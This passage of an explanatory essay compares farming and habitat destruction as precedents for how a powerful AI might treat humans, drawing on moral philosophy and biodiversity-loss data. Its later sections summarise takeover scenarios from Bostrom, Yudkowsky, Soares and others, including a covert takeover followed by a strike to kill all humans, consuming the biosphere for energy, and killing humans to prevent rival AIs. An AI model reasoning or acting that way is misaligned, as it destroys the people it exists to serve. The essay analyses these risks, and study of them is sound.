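# Habitat destruction, not farming, as the precedent for how AI might treat humans

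## What are the two precedents, and why does it matter which one fits?

People who try to predict how a very powerful AI might treat humans often start from how humans treat other animals, usually farm animals. Humans keep billions of chickens, pigs and cows because they want eggs, meat and milk. Perhaps a powerful AI would one day keep humans for what it could get from them. The treatment of wild animals is a rival precedent. Humans have taken over much of the land where wild animals once lived, often without wanting anything from the animals or giving them much thought.

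A caged hen and a woodland bird show the difference. The hen's keeper profits from selling her eggs, keeps her cage small because space costs money, and would be slightly poorer if she died. The bird, say a blackbird, nests in a small wood that a contractor fells in spring to build a car park. The nestlings die, and the parents have to look for a new territory where other blackbirds already hold the good ones. Nobody profits from what happens to the birds, because the contractor would have built the same car park for the same fee if the wood had been empty.

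### Three kinds of harm

The hen suffers exploitation, which is harm that an agent does in the course of getting something from the victim, such as meat, labour or data. The blackbird suffers side-effect harm, which an agent causes while pursuing something else and neither seeks nor profits from. Wild animals also suffer a good deal of removal, which is harm that an agent does to get rid of a being that threatens or obstructs it. A shepherd who shoots a wolf to protect the flock gets nothing from the wolf, so this is not exploitation. It is not side-effect harm either, because the shepherd wants the wolf gone.

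A rough test is to ask what would change for the person doing the harm if the victim had never been there. The farmer would lose money without the hen, and the shepherd would worry less without the wolf, but the contractor's day would be the same without the blackbird.

Moral philosophers have long discussed this distinction, mostly under the doctrine of double effect, which they trace to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of two pilots, one who bombs civilians to break the enemy's will and another who bombs a military target knowing that civilians will die.

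On a strict reading of what an agent intends, this distinction fails to separate the hen from the blackbird, though it seems to match the contrast between them. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the first pilot does not need dead civilians. He needs them to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls this the narrow conception of an intended means, on which the agent intends only what he believes he minimally needs. The same reasoning applies to the egg farmer. He has no wish for the hen to be bored or to have brittle bones, and he would not object if she laid as well in the same cage while perfectly content. On the narrow conception, her suffering is a side effect of egg production, and the two precedents become the same kind of case.

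Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoided this problem by distinguishing direct from indirect agency. Agency is direct if the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further his purpose through that involvement, and the involvement harms the victim. The harm itself need not be useful to him. Agency is indirect if the agent intends no such involvement, or if the involvement he intends is not what causes the harm. The farmer cages the hen because caged hens produce cheap eggs, and the cage harms her, so his agency is direct even if he regrets the damage to her bones. The contractor's agency is indirect because he doesn't intend to involve the blackbird in anything.

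Quinn also divided direct agency into two kinds. One kind, which philosophers call opportunistic or exploitative, "benefits from the presence of the victim". The other, which Quinn called eliminative, "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018), a paper on killing people who pose a threat through no fault of their own, quotes both definitions and adds that, as Quinn understood them, the agent intends both sorts of harm as a means. Exploitation and removal therefore correspond roughly to Quinn's opportunistic and eliminative agency. Side-effect harm is the foreseen part of what he called indirect agency, plus harm the agent never foresaw.

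Quinn's definitions sort some cases oddly. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, imagine that Jack wants to talk to Mary alone in the library. He persuades Sam to drive to a coffeehouse, foreseeing that drunk drivers racing in the area will kill him. By Quinn's definitions this is direct agency, because Jack involved Sam in a plan. Fischer and colleagues think it is intuitively a clear case of indirect agency, because Jack only wanted Sam out of the room and Sam's death didn't help him. A developer who traps the lizards on a building site and releases them somewhere worse, knowing that many will not survive, is in much the same position as Jack. Both cases are removal by the definition above, because the harm comes from getting rid of someone who was in the way, even if the agent would have been happy for the victim to thrive elsewhere.

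A side effect can be foreseen, and causing it can be inexcusable. Defenders of double effect require the good to be large enough to offset the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful ways to achieve that good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he only means to relieve pain. In another case from Fischer and colleagues, some people find a bomb next to valuable books, carry it across the library, set it down on the table where Mary is working, and run. The books would have been just as safe if Mary hadn't been there. She is in the same position as the blackbird, and few people would think better of the group because they didn't need her there. It is harder to say whether being harmed as a means is worse than being harmed as a side effect.

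Disapproval can also distort how people sort cases. Experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people are more willing to call a result intentional when they think it is wrong. Someone who hates what happened to a forest may therefore describe it as an attack on the animals, even if the loggers never thought about them.

### Four human activities

*Four types of activities that affect animals* (Fraser and MacRae, 2011), a paper in animal welfare science, sorts human effects on animals by the activity that causes them. People keep animals on farms and in homes, laboratories and zoos (Type 1). They harm animals deliberately through slaughter, hunting, pest control and toxicology testing (Type 2). They harm animals directly but unintentionally, for instance by growing crops, driving, or using artificial light at night (Type 3). They harm animals indirectly by disturbing ecological systems, for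 instance by destroying habitat, introducing foreign species, polluting, or changing the climate (Type 4).

| What someone does | Kind of harm | Quinn | Fraser and MacRae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cages a hen for her eggs | Exploitation | Direct, opportunistic | Type 1 |
| Slaughters a pig for meat | Exploitation | Direct, opportunistic | Type 2 |
| Shoots a wolf to protect sheep | Removal | Direct, eliminative | Type 2 |
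| Crushes a mouse while harvesting wheat | Side-effect harm | Indirect | Type 3 |
| Fells a blackbird's wood for a car park | Side-effect harm | Indirect | Types 3 and 4 |

The largest mismatch is in Type 2, which includes both slaughter and pest control. Both are deliberate killing, so grouping them makes sense if the aim is to make killing less painful. But they are nearly opposites for predicting what an agent will do next, because a slaughterhouse needs a continuing supply of animals, while a pest controller's customers want the animals gone for good.

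Side-effect harm falls into two of Fraser and MacRae's types because they classify harm by how it comes about. The car park belongs in both, since a falling tree kills the nestlings directly and the loss of the wood harms the parents indirectly. "Direct" also means different things in the two schemes. When a combine harvester kills a mouse, the harm is direct in Fraser and MacRae's sense, but the farmer's agency is indirect in Quinn's sense because the farmer's plan did not involve the mouse. Type 1 also includes many harmless ways of keeping animals, such as giving a dog a good home, whereas exploitation, as defined here, always involves harm.

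Habitat destruction means changing a place, for any reason, so that the animals living there can no longer feed, shelter or breed in it. Most developers who drain a marsh want dry land, and the harm to frogs is a side effect. A town that drains a marsh to get rid of mosquitoes also destroys habitat, but it harms the mosquitoes on purpose.

Fraser and MacRae say that animal welfare science and animal ethics have traditionally concentrated on Types 1 and 2, and they want both fields to cover the other two as well. The same habit may be part of why people think of farms first when they talk about AI. It is easier to identify the owner, the victim and the product on a farm than to say who harmed the blackbird and how.

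### The argument from wildlife

The argument concerns two kinds of powerful agent. The first is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. The second is an AI-empowered elite, a small group of people who control AI and so do not need everyone else's labour, taxes or soldiers. Past rulers, however brutal, did need other people to grow food and fight wars.

It also relies on three reasons people have for sparing a thing. Use value is what something is worth to people because they consume it, work it, visit it or sell it. A wood has use value to the timber merchant and to the family that walks there on Sundays. Aesthetic value is what something is worth because people enjoy its beauty or find it interesting. Existence value is what people would give to keep a thing in existence even if they never see or use it, like the money someone in Oslo might send to save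 a parrot in New Zealand.

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most human harm to wild animals is side-effect harm.
2. A superintelligence, or an AI-empowered elite, may have no use for most humans.
3. A stronger agent treats beings that are of no use to it, but that occupy resources it wants, in the way humans treat wildlife and not in the way they treat livestock.
4. So what would protect those humans is whatever protects wildlife.

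The first premise is a claim about causes, and much depends on whether one counts individual deaths or shrinking populations. Fishing is a form of exploitation and kills enormous numbers of wild animals, so a count of deaths might give a different result from a count of shrinking populations, where the loss of land and other living space is a larger factor.

The second premise is only a possibility. People could stay useful for longer than the argument implies, or become useful in ways they would not welcome, such as being experimental subjects. In either case, farming would be the better precedent.

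The argument depends most on the third premise, that the stronger agent has no special regard for the weaker one. This premise is probably also the easiest to doubt. It roughly fits the indifferent AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have described, but it is much less obviously true of a human elite. Humans usually treat a stranger better than a blackbird, even when they have no use for the stranger, because they have consciences, laws, and some expectation of being strangers themselves one day. The comparison with blackbirds could also be too mild, since some wild animals are obstacles. Humans who could switch off an AI or storm a palace might seem more like wolves to the AI or elite they threatened.

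Farms also guarantee nothing to animals they have no use for. In most countries, hatcheries kill the male chicks of egg-laying breeds soon after they hatch, because the chicks will never lay eggs and would cost money to feed. This partly supports the third premise, because having no use spares the chicks from exploitation but gives them nothing in its place. However, the hatcheries kill them deliberately, not as a side effect of doing something else.

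If the first three premises hold, the fourth is less comforting than it may sound. People protect wildlife partly for its use value, such as tourism revenue or deer for hunters next year. The second premise rules out use value for humans. That leaves aesthetic value, existence value and any laws based on them, and the superintelligence or the elite would have to value humans in those ways. Each premise could fail without the others, and the following sections test them in turn.

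### What hangs on the choice

If farming is the right precedent, the harm to expect is confinement, with AI arranging human lives around what they produce. AI would have a reason to keep humans alive and even to breed more of them. If the right precedent is habitat destruction, such as clearing land for a car park, the harm is loss of living space, which for humans could mean losing farmland, water, energy or a tolerable climate. AI would then have no reason to hold humans captive or to keep them alive.

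The two precedents also differ in which motive to look for. Someone worried about exploitation would ask what a powerful AI could want from people, while someone worried about side-effect harm would ask what it could want that people happen to be using. Evidence that an AI bears humans no ill will would not reassure either of them very much, since an egg farmer bears hens no ill will, and a contractor who clears birds' habitat may feed the birds in his own garden.

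The two precedents differ most in their remedies. Fraser and MacRae say that for animals people keep, the challenge is to improve their care, sometimes by finding arrangements that benefit both sides. For unintended and indirect harm, the tasks they list are to understand the harm, to motivate people to recognise and avoid it, and to find less harmful ways of reaching the same goals. A victim of exploitation that can bargain also has some leverage, because it can withhold what the exploiter wants. Workers can strike, for example, but people who simply live on land that someone else wants have nothing comparable to withhold.

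A remedy for exploitation can make the other problem worse. When tractors replaced draught horses by doing their work more cheaply, farmers no longer had a reason to overwork horses or to breed so many of them. Replacing human labour with machines would likewise remove one motive for mistreating workers, but it would also remove a reason that employers and governments have had for keeping them fed, healthy and housed.

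## Is most harm to wild animals a side effect of using land and resources?

The argument's first premise is that most human harm to wild animals is a side effect of using land and resources. Ecologists have collected a lot of relevant evidence, mostly while studying why species are disappearing. But they classify causes by what people do to an ecosystem and seldom ask whether people wanted anything from the animals, so their results need some re-sorting before they can support or undermine the premise.

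### Ranking the causes of decline

*The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) compares five causes: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation of natural resources, pollution, climate change, and invasive species, which do damage in places where people have introduced them. The work grew out of a global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews the state of nature.

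Jaureguiberry and colleagues used only studies that compared at least two of the five causes. Counting the papers on each cause would have been misleading, because researchers study some causes, above all climate change, much more than others. The team's searches found 45,162 papers. They screened 3,822, read 575 in full and found 163 with usable comparisons. They based the overall ranking on 154 of those.

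They then compared the threats in each study two at a time. If a study found that farming had hurt a region's birds more than hunting, and hunting more than pollution, then land use beat exploitation and pollution, and exploitation beat pollution. A win scored one point and a tie half a point. Comparisons carried more weight if they covered larger areas or aspects of biodiversity that few people had studied. Finally, the team resampled the studies 10,000 times to see how much the ranking depended on the particular studies included.

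Land and sea use came first, direct exploitation second and pollution third. The gap between the first two was negligible (P = 0.92, when researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to call a difference real), so these studies give no reason to rank land and sea use above exploitation worldwide. Both were clearly ahead of climate change and invasive species. On land, though, land use was clearly ahead of exploitation (P = 0.026), and it also came first in fresh water. At sea, exploitation came first and climate change second. Exploitation also ranked first in Africa and the Americas, but the differences between regions could be due to chance.

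Nearly 30% of the contests went against the overall ranking. The ranking also doesn't show what share of the loss each cause accounts for, because too few of the studies had measured how much damage each cause did. Land use could rank first on land while causing 40% of the loss or 80% of it, and a premise about "most" harm depends on that share. The studies covered vertebrates far better than insects or plants. Jaureguiberry and colleagues add that exploitation may rank high in data on population sizes partly because people tend to monitor the species they catch.

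Sean Maxwell and colleagues had ranked the threats differently in 2016 by counting the species each one affected. They looked at 8,688 species on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) catalogue of how close species are to extinction. Overexploitation threatened 72% of them, agriculture 62% and climate change 19%, according to the University of Queensland's *Guns, nets and bulldozers driving species loss* (2016). The figures add up to more than 100% because many species face several threats. A rhinoceros species that is losing its forest and being poached counts once under each threat, even if poachers do nearly all the damage. The count therefore measures how widespread a threat is, which may differ from how much harm it does.

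The order also depends on which species one counts. Agriculture threatens 70% of land vertebrate species and logging 46%, according to Red List figures in *LIFE*, a paper on mapping how changes in land cover affect extinction.

By December 2026 the Red List included 50,633 threatened species, up from 40,084 in 2021, according to the Serbian news report *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026), which lists loss of natural habitat among the main causes. Most of that rise probably comes from the IUCN assessing more species. The threatened share of assessed species is 28%, the same as in the 2025 update, for which The Wildlife Society gives 48,646 threatened species out of 172,620.

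IPBES put the number of threatened animal and plant species much higher, at about a million, including many the IUCN has never assessed. *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* cites this estimate and the finding that people have significantly altered about 75% of the land, mainly through farming, cities and infrastructure.

### What ecologists mean by exploitation

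Ecologists use the word "exploitation" more broadly than the definition above, so the near tie between land use and exploitation is less damaging to the premise than it looks. For Jaureguiberry and colleagues, the word mostly means fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade. Logging exploits the trees, but it harms a woodpecker nesting in one of them as a side effect, as with the blackbird at the car park.

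Maxwell's team counted logging as overexploitation, and in their analysis it threatened more than 4,000 of the 6,241 species in that category. Some of those species may be timber trees, which loggers want, but for animals such as monkeys and shrews the harm is nearly always a side effect.

Most of the harm from pollution, climate change and invasive species is also a side effect. The Red List now classes the hooded seal as endangered, and The Wildlife Society links the trouble facing Arctic seals to the loss of the sea ice where they breed, feed and rest. People destroyed this habitat by burning oil and coal, for reasons that had nothing to do with the seals. Most of the rats that reached remote islands and ate the seabirds' eggs got there as stowaways.

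Farmers shoot and poison animals that eat their crops or livestock. The five causes have no separate heading for this kind of removal, so some of it may be counted under hunting or farming.

Causes also combine, so some deaths do not fit a single category. *Circling the drain*, a paper on the extinction crisis, describes rainforest in Veracruz, Mexico, where clearing left too little habitat for large animals and let poachers into parts of the forest they could not reach before. If a poacher shoots a deer he could reach only because a rancher cleared the forest next to it, the death is exploitation by the poacher and partly a side effect of the ranching.

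Even so, once logging's animal victims move to the other column, the premise looks fairly secure for the decline of species on land.

### Counting deaths instead

The premise is much weaker if every animal that people kill counts equally, because fishing exploits animals directly and kills so many of them. Governments report their fish catches to the United Nations by weight. Dividing the tonnage of each species by the typical weight of one fish gives an average of between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. More than a quarter were anchoveta, a small fish that Peru and Chile catch in huge quantities. Around half of the fish go into fishmeal and fish oil, most of which feeds farmed fish.

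These figures leave out illegal catches, fish that die after escaping a net, and unwanted animals that fishers throw back. Harm to the unwanted catch is a side effect of fishing. That catch came to about 9 million tonnes a year in the early 2010s, compared with a recorded catch of more than 70 million tonnes of fish alone.

No comparable worldwide count exists for side-effect deaths. The estimates below cover particular countries and particular groups of animals.

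| Cause | What the estimate covers | Deaths a year | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | Wild fish in recorded catches, worldwide | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion | Exploitation |
| Land clearing | Mammals, birds and reptiles in two Australian states | More than 50 million | Side-effect harm |
| Growing crops | Animals in US fields | Up to 7.3 billion, probably far fewer | Mostly side-effect harm |
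| Traffic | Birds on US roads | 89 to 340 million | Side-effect harm |
| Pesticides | Birds on US farmland | About 67 million | Side-effect harm |

The land-clearing figure comes from *The invisible harm* (Finn and Stephens, 2017), a review of how clearing native vegetation affects individual animals in Queensland and New South Wales. Finn and Stephens multiplied earlier researchers' figures for animals per hectare by the area that landholders now clear each year, on the assumption that nearly all the animals die. In 2004, an Australian government report used the same approach for the whole country and arrived at about 95 million deaths, which it called "a very rough indicator, rather than a serious estimate".

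The figure for crops is even less certain. The philosophers Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey calculated it from earlier estimates to show how little anyone knows, and they thought it was probably much too high. One difficulty is deciding which deaths to include. When Tom Tew and David Macdonald put radio collars on wood mice in English cereal fields, the harvest killed about 3% of them, but owls, weasels and other predators killed around half soon afterwards, once the mice had lost their cover. Including the deaths from predators could make a count of harvest deaths more than ten times larger.

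The bird estimates are only somewhat better. In the traffic estimate by Scott Loss and colleagues, the top of the range is almost four times the bottom. David Pimentel reached the pesticide figure by assuming that one in ten exposed birds dies.

But the gap is so wide that better data probably wouldn't close it. The Australian estimate for 2004 is equivalent to about 220 animals per hectare. At that density, people would have to clear about 5 billion hectares a year, a third of all the land on Earth, to kill as many animals as the lower estimate for fishing. The world has about ten times as much cropland as the United States, so even the US figure of 7.3 billion deaths would scale up to only about 70 billion.

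Insects could change the result again. There is no useful count of how many insecticides kill. Many of these deaths are removal, because the farmer is trying to get rid of aphids or caterpillars, and others are side effects, as when the same spray kills bees. The comparison is therefore unsettled for anyone who counts an insect as equal to a fish, though people who give insects little or no weight can ignore these deaths.

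The claim that most harm to wild animals is a side effect of using land and resources is false for vertebrate deaths, because of fishing. It can still be true for declining species, because fishing and habitat destruction affect populations differently. Fishers can take a large share of a fish population every year for decades if the survivors breed fast enough, and they have a reason to want the population to last, even though they often overfish. Building a car park on blackbird habitat also removes the place where later generations would have lived.

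Animals can also recover more easily from exploitation than from habitat destruction, because their habitat is often still there. Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, reports that the number of sei whales has roughly tripled since the 1970s under international protection. Whalers had killed most of the whales but had not destroyed their habitat.

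### What happens to an animal when its habitat goes

Contractors in Australia mostly clear bush with earth-moving or forestry machines, or by dragging a chain between two tractors. They often push the fallen trees into heaps and later burn or chip them. Finn and Stephens describe the injuries to animals, drawing partly on the experience of staff at a wildlife hospital. Falling boughs crush some animals. Others are asleep in a tree hollow when the trunk hits the ground, and the sudden stop tears their internal organs. Machines bury echidnas and lizards alive, and animals sheltering in the heaps burn with them. Most injured animals never reach a vet because nobody finds them.

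The machines cause only some of the deaths directly. In one forest in southwestern Australia, a researcher found 65 possums in the hollows of trees that loggers had felled, and 17% of them had died in the fall. Most sugar gliders glide clear as the tree comes down, but when foresters clear-felled a block where researchers were studying them, more than 90% of the animals died. Most lost weight, lost the young in their pouches, and presumably died within a week.

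Animals that survive the felling of the trees die later because the ground is hotter and drier, there is little to eat, and there is nowhere to hide from foxes, dogs or birds of prey. Hunger and long-term stress weaken the immune system, so infections that a healthy animal would recover from become dangerous. The decline can take months. Lumholtz's tree-kangaroos, which live in the rainforests of Queensland, kept living among the fallen trees until the landholder burned the debris to make pasture, but their death rate still seems to have risen. There were signs that dogs or dingoes had killed some of them and that disease had killed others.

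Many animals don't try to move when their habitat is destroyed, because they are strongly attached to a small home range. Few of the gliders moved into a neighbouring patch of forest, even though researchers had already emptied it of other gliders. Animals that do leave may have to cross roads or get past fences. If they reach good habitat, others of their species usually live there already and will fight to keep it, and crowding helps disease spread.

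Clearing part of a site can also reduce an animal population by a larger share than the share of land cleared. One site in New South Wales had at least 15 to 20 eastern pygmy-possums, but only 5 to 8 remained within a year after 30% of the land was cleared. The clearing coincided with the breeding season, which probably made the decline worse.

The person clearing the land may regret the harm, but Finn and Stephens argue that a decision to clear is also a decision to kill most of the animals living there, because ecologists agree that clearing kills most of them. Under the doctrine of double effect, the deaths are a foreseen side effect, or at least one that anyone who asked an ecologist would foresee.

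### From lost land to lost species

Ecologists have a simple formula for what habitat loss does to the number of species. Larger areas contain more species, but doubling the area does not double the number. The usual way to write this is

S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant that depends on the region and the type of organism, and z describes how quickly the number of species rises with area. For islands, z is often about 0.25.

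The predicted share of species that survive clearing is the new number of species divided by the old one. The constant c cancels out, leaving the fraction of the area that remains, raised to the power z. If people clear 90% of a forest and z is 0.25, the forest eventually keeps about 56% of its species (0.1^0.25 ≈ 0.56) and loses 44%.

Species losses speed up as the forest shrinks. A forest with 100 species would keep about 84 after losing half its area, 56 after losing 90%, and 32 after losing 99%. Because the formula counts only species, it can make habitat destruction, especially early clearing, look much milder than it is for individual animals. If animals live at roughly the same density everywhere, clearing 90% of the forest destroys the homes of 90% of them, including most members of the species that survive.

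The formula's accuracy is disputed. Its result depends heavily on z. For the same forest, a z of 0.15 gives a loss of 29%, and a z of 0.35 gives 55%. The formula also predicts global extinctions only for species found only in that forest, because species that live elsewhere too will survive there.

Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell made a more basic objection in 2011, that running the formula backwards overestimates extinctions. Ecologists get z by surveying larger and larger areas and noting when each new species appears. They count a species as soon as they find one individual, but it dies out only when clearing has destroyed the home of every individual, and that usually takes a much larger area.

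Other ecologists replied that He and Hubbell had counted only the species that go extinct immediately, when the last of their habitat is destroyed. The formula is meant to predict the eventual total, including species that survive for a while in the remaining habitat. This reply seems fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because any predicted extinction that hasn't happened can always be counted as still to come.

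Ecologists call this backlog extinction debt. A few dozen birds in the last tenth of a forest may keep breeding for years, but inbreeding weakens such a small population, one bad winter can kill it, and no newcomers arrive to replace the losses. Long-lived animals can survive for decades in a place where they no longer raise enough young to replace themselves. Thomas Brooks and colleagues studied birds in fragments of Kenya's Kakamega Forest and estimated that a fragment of about 1,000 hectares takes roughly 50 years to lose half the species it will eventually lose. *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change* reports lags among vertebrates more generally and treats them as a reason to act quickly.

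Species can die out long after people destroy their habitat, so today's lists of extinct species understate the harm people have already caused. The delay makes this side-effect harm easy to overlook, but it also gives people some time to restore habitat before the remaining species die out.

Counts of extinctions also leave out declines in species that still survive. Price (2026), in *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend*, reports that populations of thousands of vertebrate species fell by 73% on average between 1970 and 2022. This figure averages the declines in separate populations, so it doesn't mean that the total number of wild vertebrates fell by 73%. The populations include fish, so fishing accounts for part of the fall.

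### Farms as a cause of lost habitat

Farming and habitat destruction are harder to separate than the example of the hen and the blackbird suggested, because farming causes most habitat destruction. Jaureguiberry and colleagues describe land-use change as mainly the spread and intensification of crop and livestock farming. Landholders in Queensland cleared 296,000 hectares of woody vegetation in 2014–15, and 91% of that was for pasture, according to state figures that Finn and Stephens cite.

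Livestock take up so much land because they need pasture, fields to grow their feed, or both. The paper *Ultimate drivers of native biodiversity change in agricultural systems* predicts that a growing middle class will buy more meat, dairy, leather and wool, and that farmers will meet part of the demand by taking over more natural land.

A Queensland rancher may therefore exploit cattle and starve gliders on the same land to sell beef. The distinction still holds, because the rancher profits only from the cattle, but farming and habitat destruction can occur together. An agent that finds some beings useful may push others off their land to make room for the useful ones. People who ask only whether a powerful AI would treat humans as livestock or as wildlife could miss the possibility that it would treat some humans as livestock and others as wildlife.

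Replacing draught horses with tractors removed a reason to keep horses alive. But at least among animals, reducing exploitation can also reduce side-effect harm. If people ate less beef, farmers would exploit fewer cattle and have less reason to clear the gliders' forest.

### Whether fewer wild animals means more harm

Some writers on wild-animal suffering, most prominently Brian Tomasik, doubt that shrinking wildlife populations are bad for animals overall. Most species produce far more young than can survive. A frog may lay thousands of eggs in her life, but if the population is stable, only about two offspring per pair live to breed. The rest starve, dry out or are eaten, often within days of hatching. If these young can suffer, and if their short lives contain more pain than pleasure, then draining a pond prevents more suffering in later generations than it causes in the present one.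 Tomasik includes insects, which makes the numbers enormous, and thinks habitat loss probably reduces suffering on balance.

Finn and Stephens accept that wild animals suffer severely even when people do not harm them. Still, Tomasik's conclusion depends on several unresolved questions. Newly hatched frogs and insects may feel little or nothing. Clearing a forest may leave fewer gliders but many small animals, since well-watered, manured pasture can support large numbers of insects and worms. There is also a philosophical disagreement about whether preventing one animal's unhappy life makes up for another's painful death.

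The premise holds even if Tomasik is right, because it concerns how people harm animals, not whether total suffering increases. A glider that starves after clear-felling is worse off than it would have been, even if fewer gliders are then born to suffer. But his argument is a good reason not to treat population decline itself as a measure of harm. The harm is the injury, hunger and failed breeding that cause the decline. His argument also applies poorly to humans, who have few children and mostly think their lives are worth living.

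### A narrower premise

The first premise holds if it is limited to the decline of land animals. Most of the human pressure that shrinks their populations and drives their species towards extinction is side-effect harm, mostly habitat destruction. Nobody has measured these shares directly, so "most" is inferred from rankings and counts of threatened species.

Fish are less of a problem for the argument than you might expect from their numbers, because people exploit fish for use, and the argument's second premise supposes an agent that has no use for most humans. The closest parallel is with wild animals that people don't want to eat, sell or hunt. People harm these animals either as a side effect or by deliberately removing them. Habitat loss almost certainly harms land vertebrates more than deliberate attempts to get rid of predators and pests do. But deliberate removal may well be the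 larger harm to insects, since farmers poison them over huge areas.

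## Would a superintelligence with no use for humans fit this pattern?

Writers on AI have compared humans to displaced wildlife for more than a decade, mostly to explain how an AI could kill everyone without bearing anyone ill will. In the takeover scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI improves its own abilities, prepares in secret and then acts openly. It might begin with a strike that kills all humans so that they can't interfere. But if it were sure nobody could stop it, it might not target humans at all. They might die from "habitat destruction" as the AI covered the Earth's surface, perhaps within days or weeks, with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputers and rocket launchers.

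The physicist Stephen Hawking made a similar comparison in a 2015 Reddit Q&A. He wrote that someone in charge of a hydroelectric dam may have nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill in the valley. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, used roads as his example in the documentary *iHuman* (2019). He said that people don't hate animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities, and that he expected autonomous AIs to treat humans the same way by default.

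Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome is that AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

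People often quote these comparisons alongside an older line from Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. That AI is as indifferent as the dam builder, but the harm is different because the dam builder has no use for ants. An AI that wanted the atoms in your body would be exploiting you, much as a whaler exploits a whale.

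### Soares's argument from indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) assumes an AI completely indifferent to humans and all other sentient life, and asks why it wouldn't leave them alone.

He first argues that living things contain a lot of energy, and that an AI could burn them to do whatever it was doing faster or better. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy it receives from sunlight in a day. The rest of the solar system has far more energy, but he argues that the AI could harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as it got more energy out of each than it spent on the harvesting. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

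Soares's next reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all well enough to stop them.

Soares says cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn their matter into something more useful than a cow. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car was invented, and the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them too, but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

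Under the energy argument, an AI has very little reason to target people in particular. By Soares's figure, the whole biosphere holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and the AI could burn it only once. If each human body holds about 500 megajoules of chemical energy, all eight billion together hold less than the Earth receives from the Sun in half a minute. An AI would be very unlikely to build the equipment just to burn people, though one that was already burning forests might not avoid the people in them.

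Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who thinks that sparing humans would require very little of an AI, suggested a simpler route in a comment under Soares's post, in which rapid industrial growth wrecks the Earth's climate as a by-product. Christiano considers this much more important and easier to believe than the Dyson sphere. Climate damage is also closer to what has happened to animals such as Arctic seals, which are losing their sea ice.

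Christiano's route requires an AI that wants a great deal of industry. The usual argument is that nearly any large goal requires energy and matter. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes could satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the agents are rivals.

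Grace doubts that this reasoning will apply to most AIs. It works for an agent that consistently maximises something, but an agent can have a goal without doing that. A thermostat, for example, has a goal of sorts. A cleverer one might also open and close the windows, and an extreme one might build a mining empire to make sure the room stayed at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. AI customers have good reason to buy something much less extreme, because they would have to live with the side effects. Some goals are also easy to satisfy, or concern only the near future.

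But competition could push AIs with modest goals in the same direction. In the interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Damon Binder, who studies how fast an automated economy could grow, discusses why competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back. An AI that would otherwise need only a small factory may need a large one if its rivals are building them.

### How soon waste heat could make the Earth unlivable

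Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets hotter, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If machines release extra heat from nuclear fusion, for example, the surface warms until the outgoing radiation balances the total again. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple model of this, which one can write as

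ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/H)^(1/4) − 1]

where ΔT is the warming, T is the present average surface temperature (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and H is the heat that the same square metre absorbs from the Sun, about 238 watts on average. Q is now only about 0.04 watts. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap about 2.7 watts, so waste heat contributes almost nothing to global warming today.

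Suppose the limit is 12 °C of warming. Balbi and Lingam take this figure from work by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, as the point where large parts of the Earth could become uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. The temperature would rise from 288 to 300 kelvin. 300/288 to the fourth power is about 1.177, so waste heat would have to reach 17.7% of the heat from the Sun, or about 42 watts per square metre. That is roughly 1,050 times today's level, or ten doublings.

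| Warming | What could happen | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years if it doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Biodiversity collapses worldwide | 510 times | 315 | 45 | 9 |
| 12 °C | Large areas become too hot for mammals | 1,050 times | 350 | 50 | 10 |
| 42 °C | The Earth starts to lose its water | 4,300 times | 420 | 60 | 12 |
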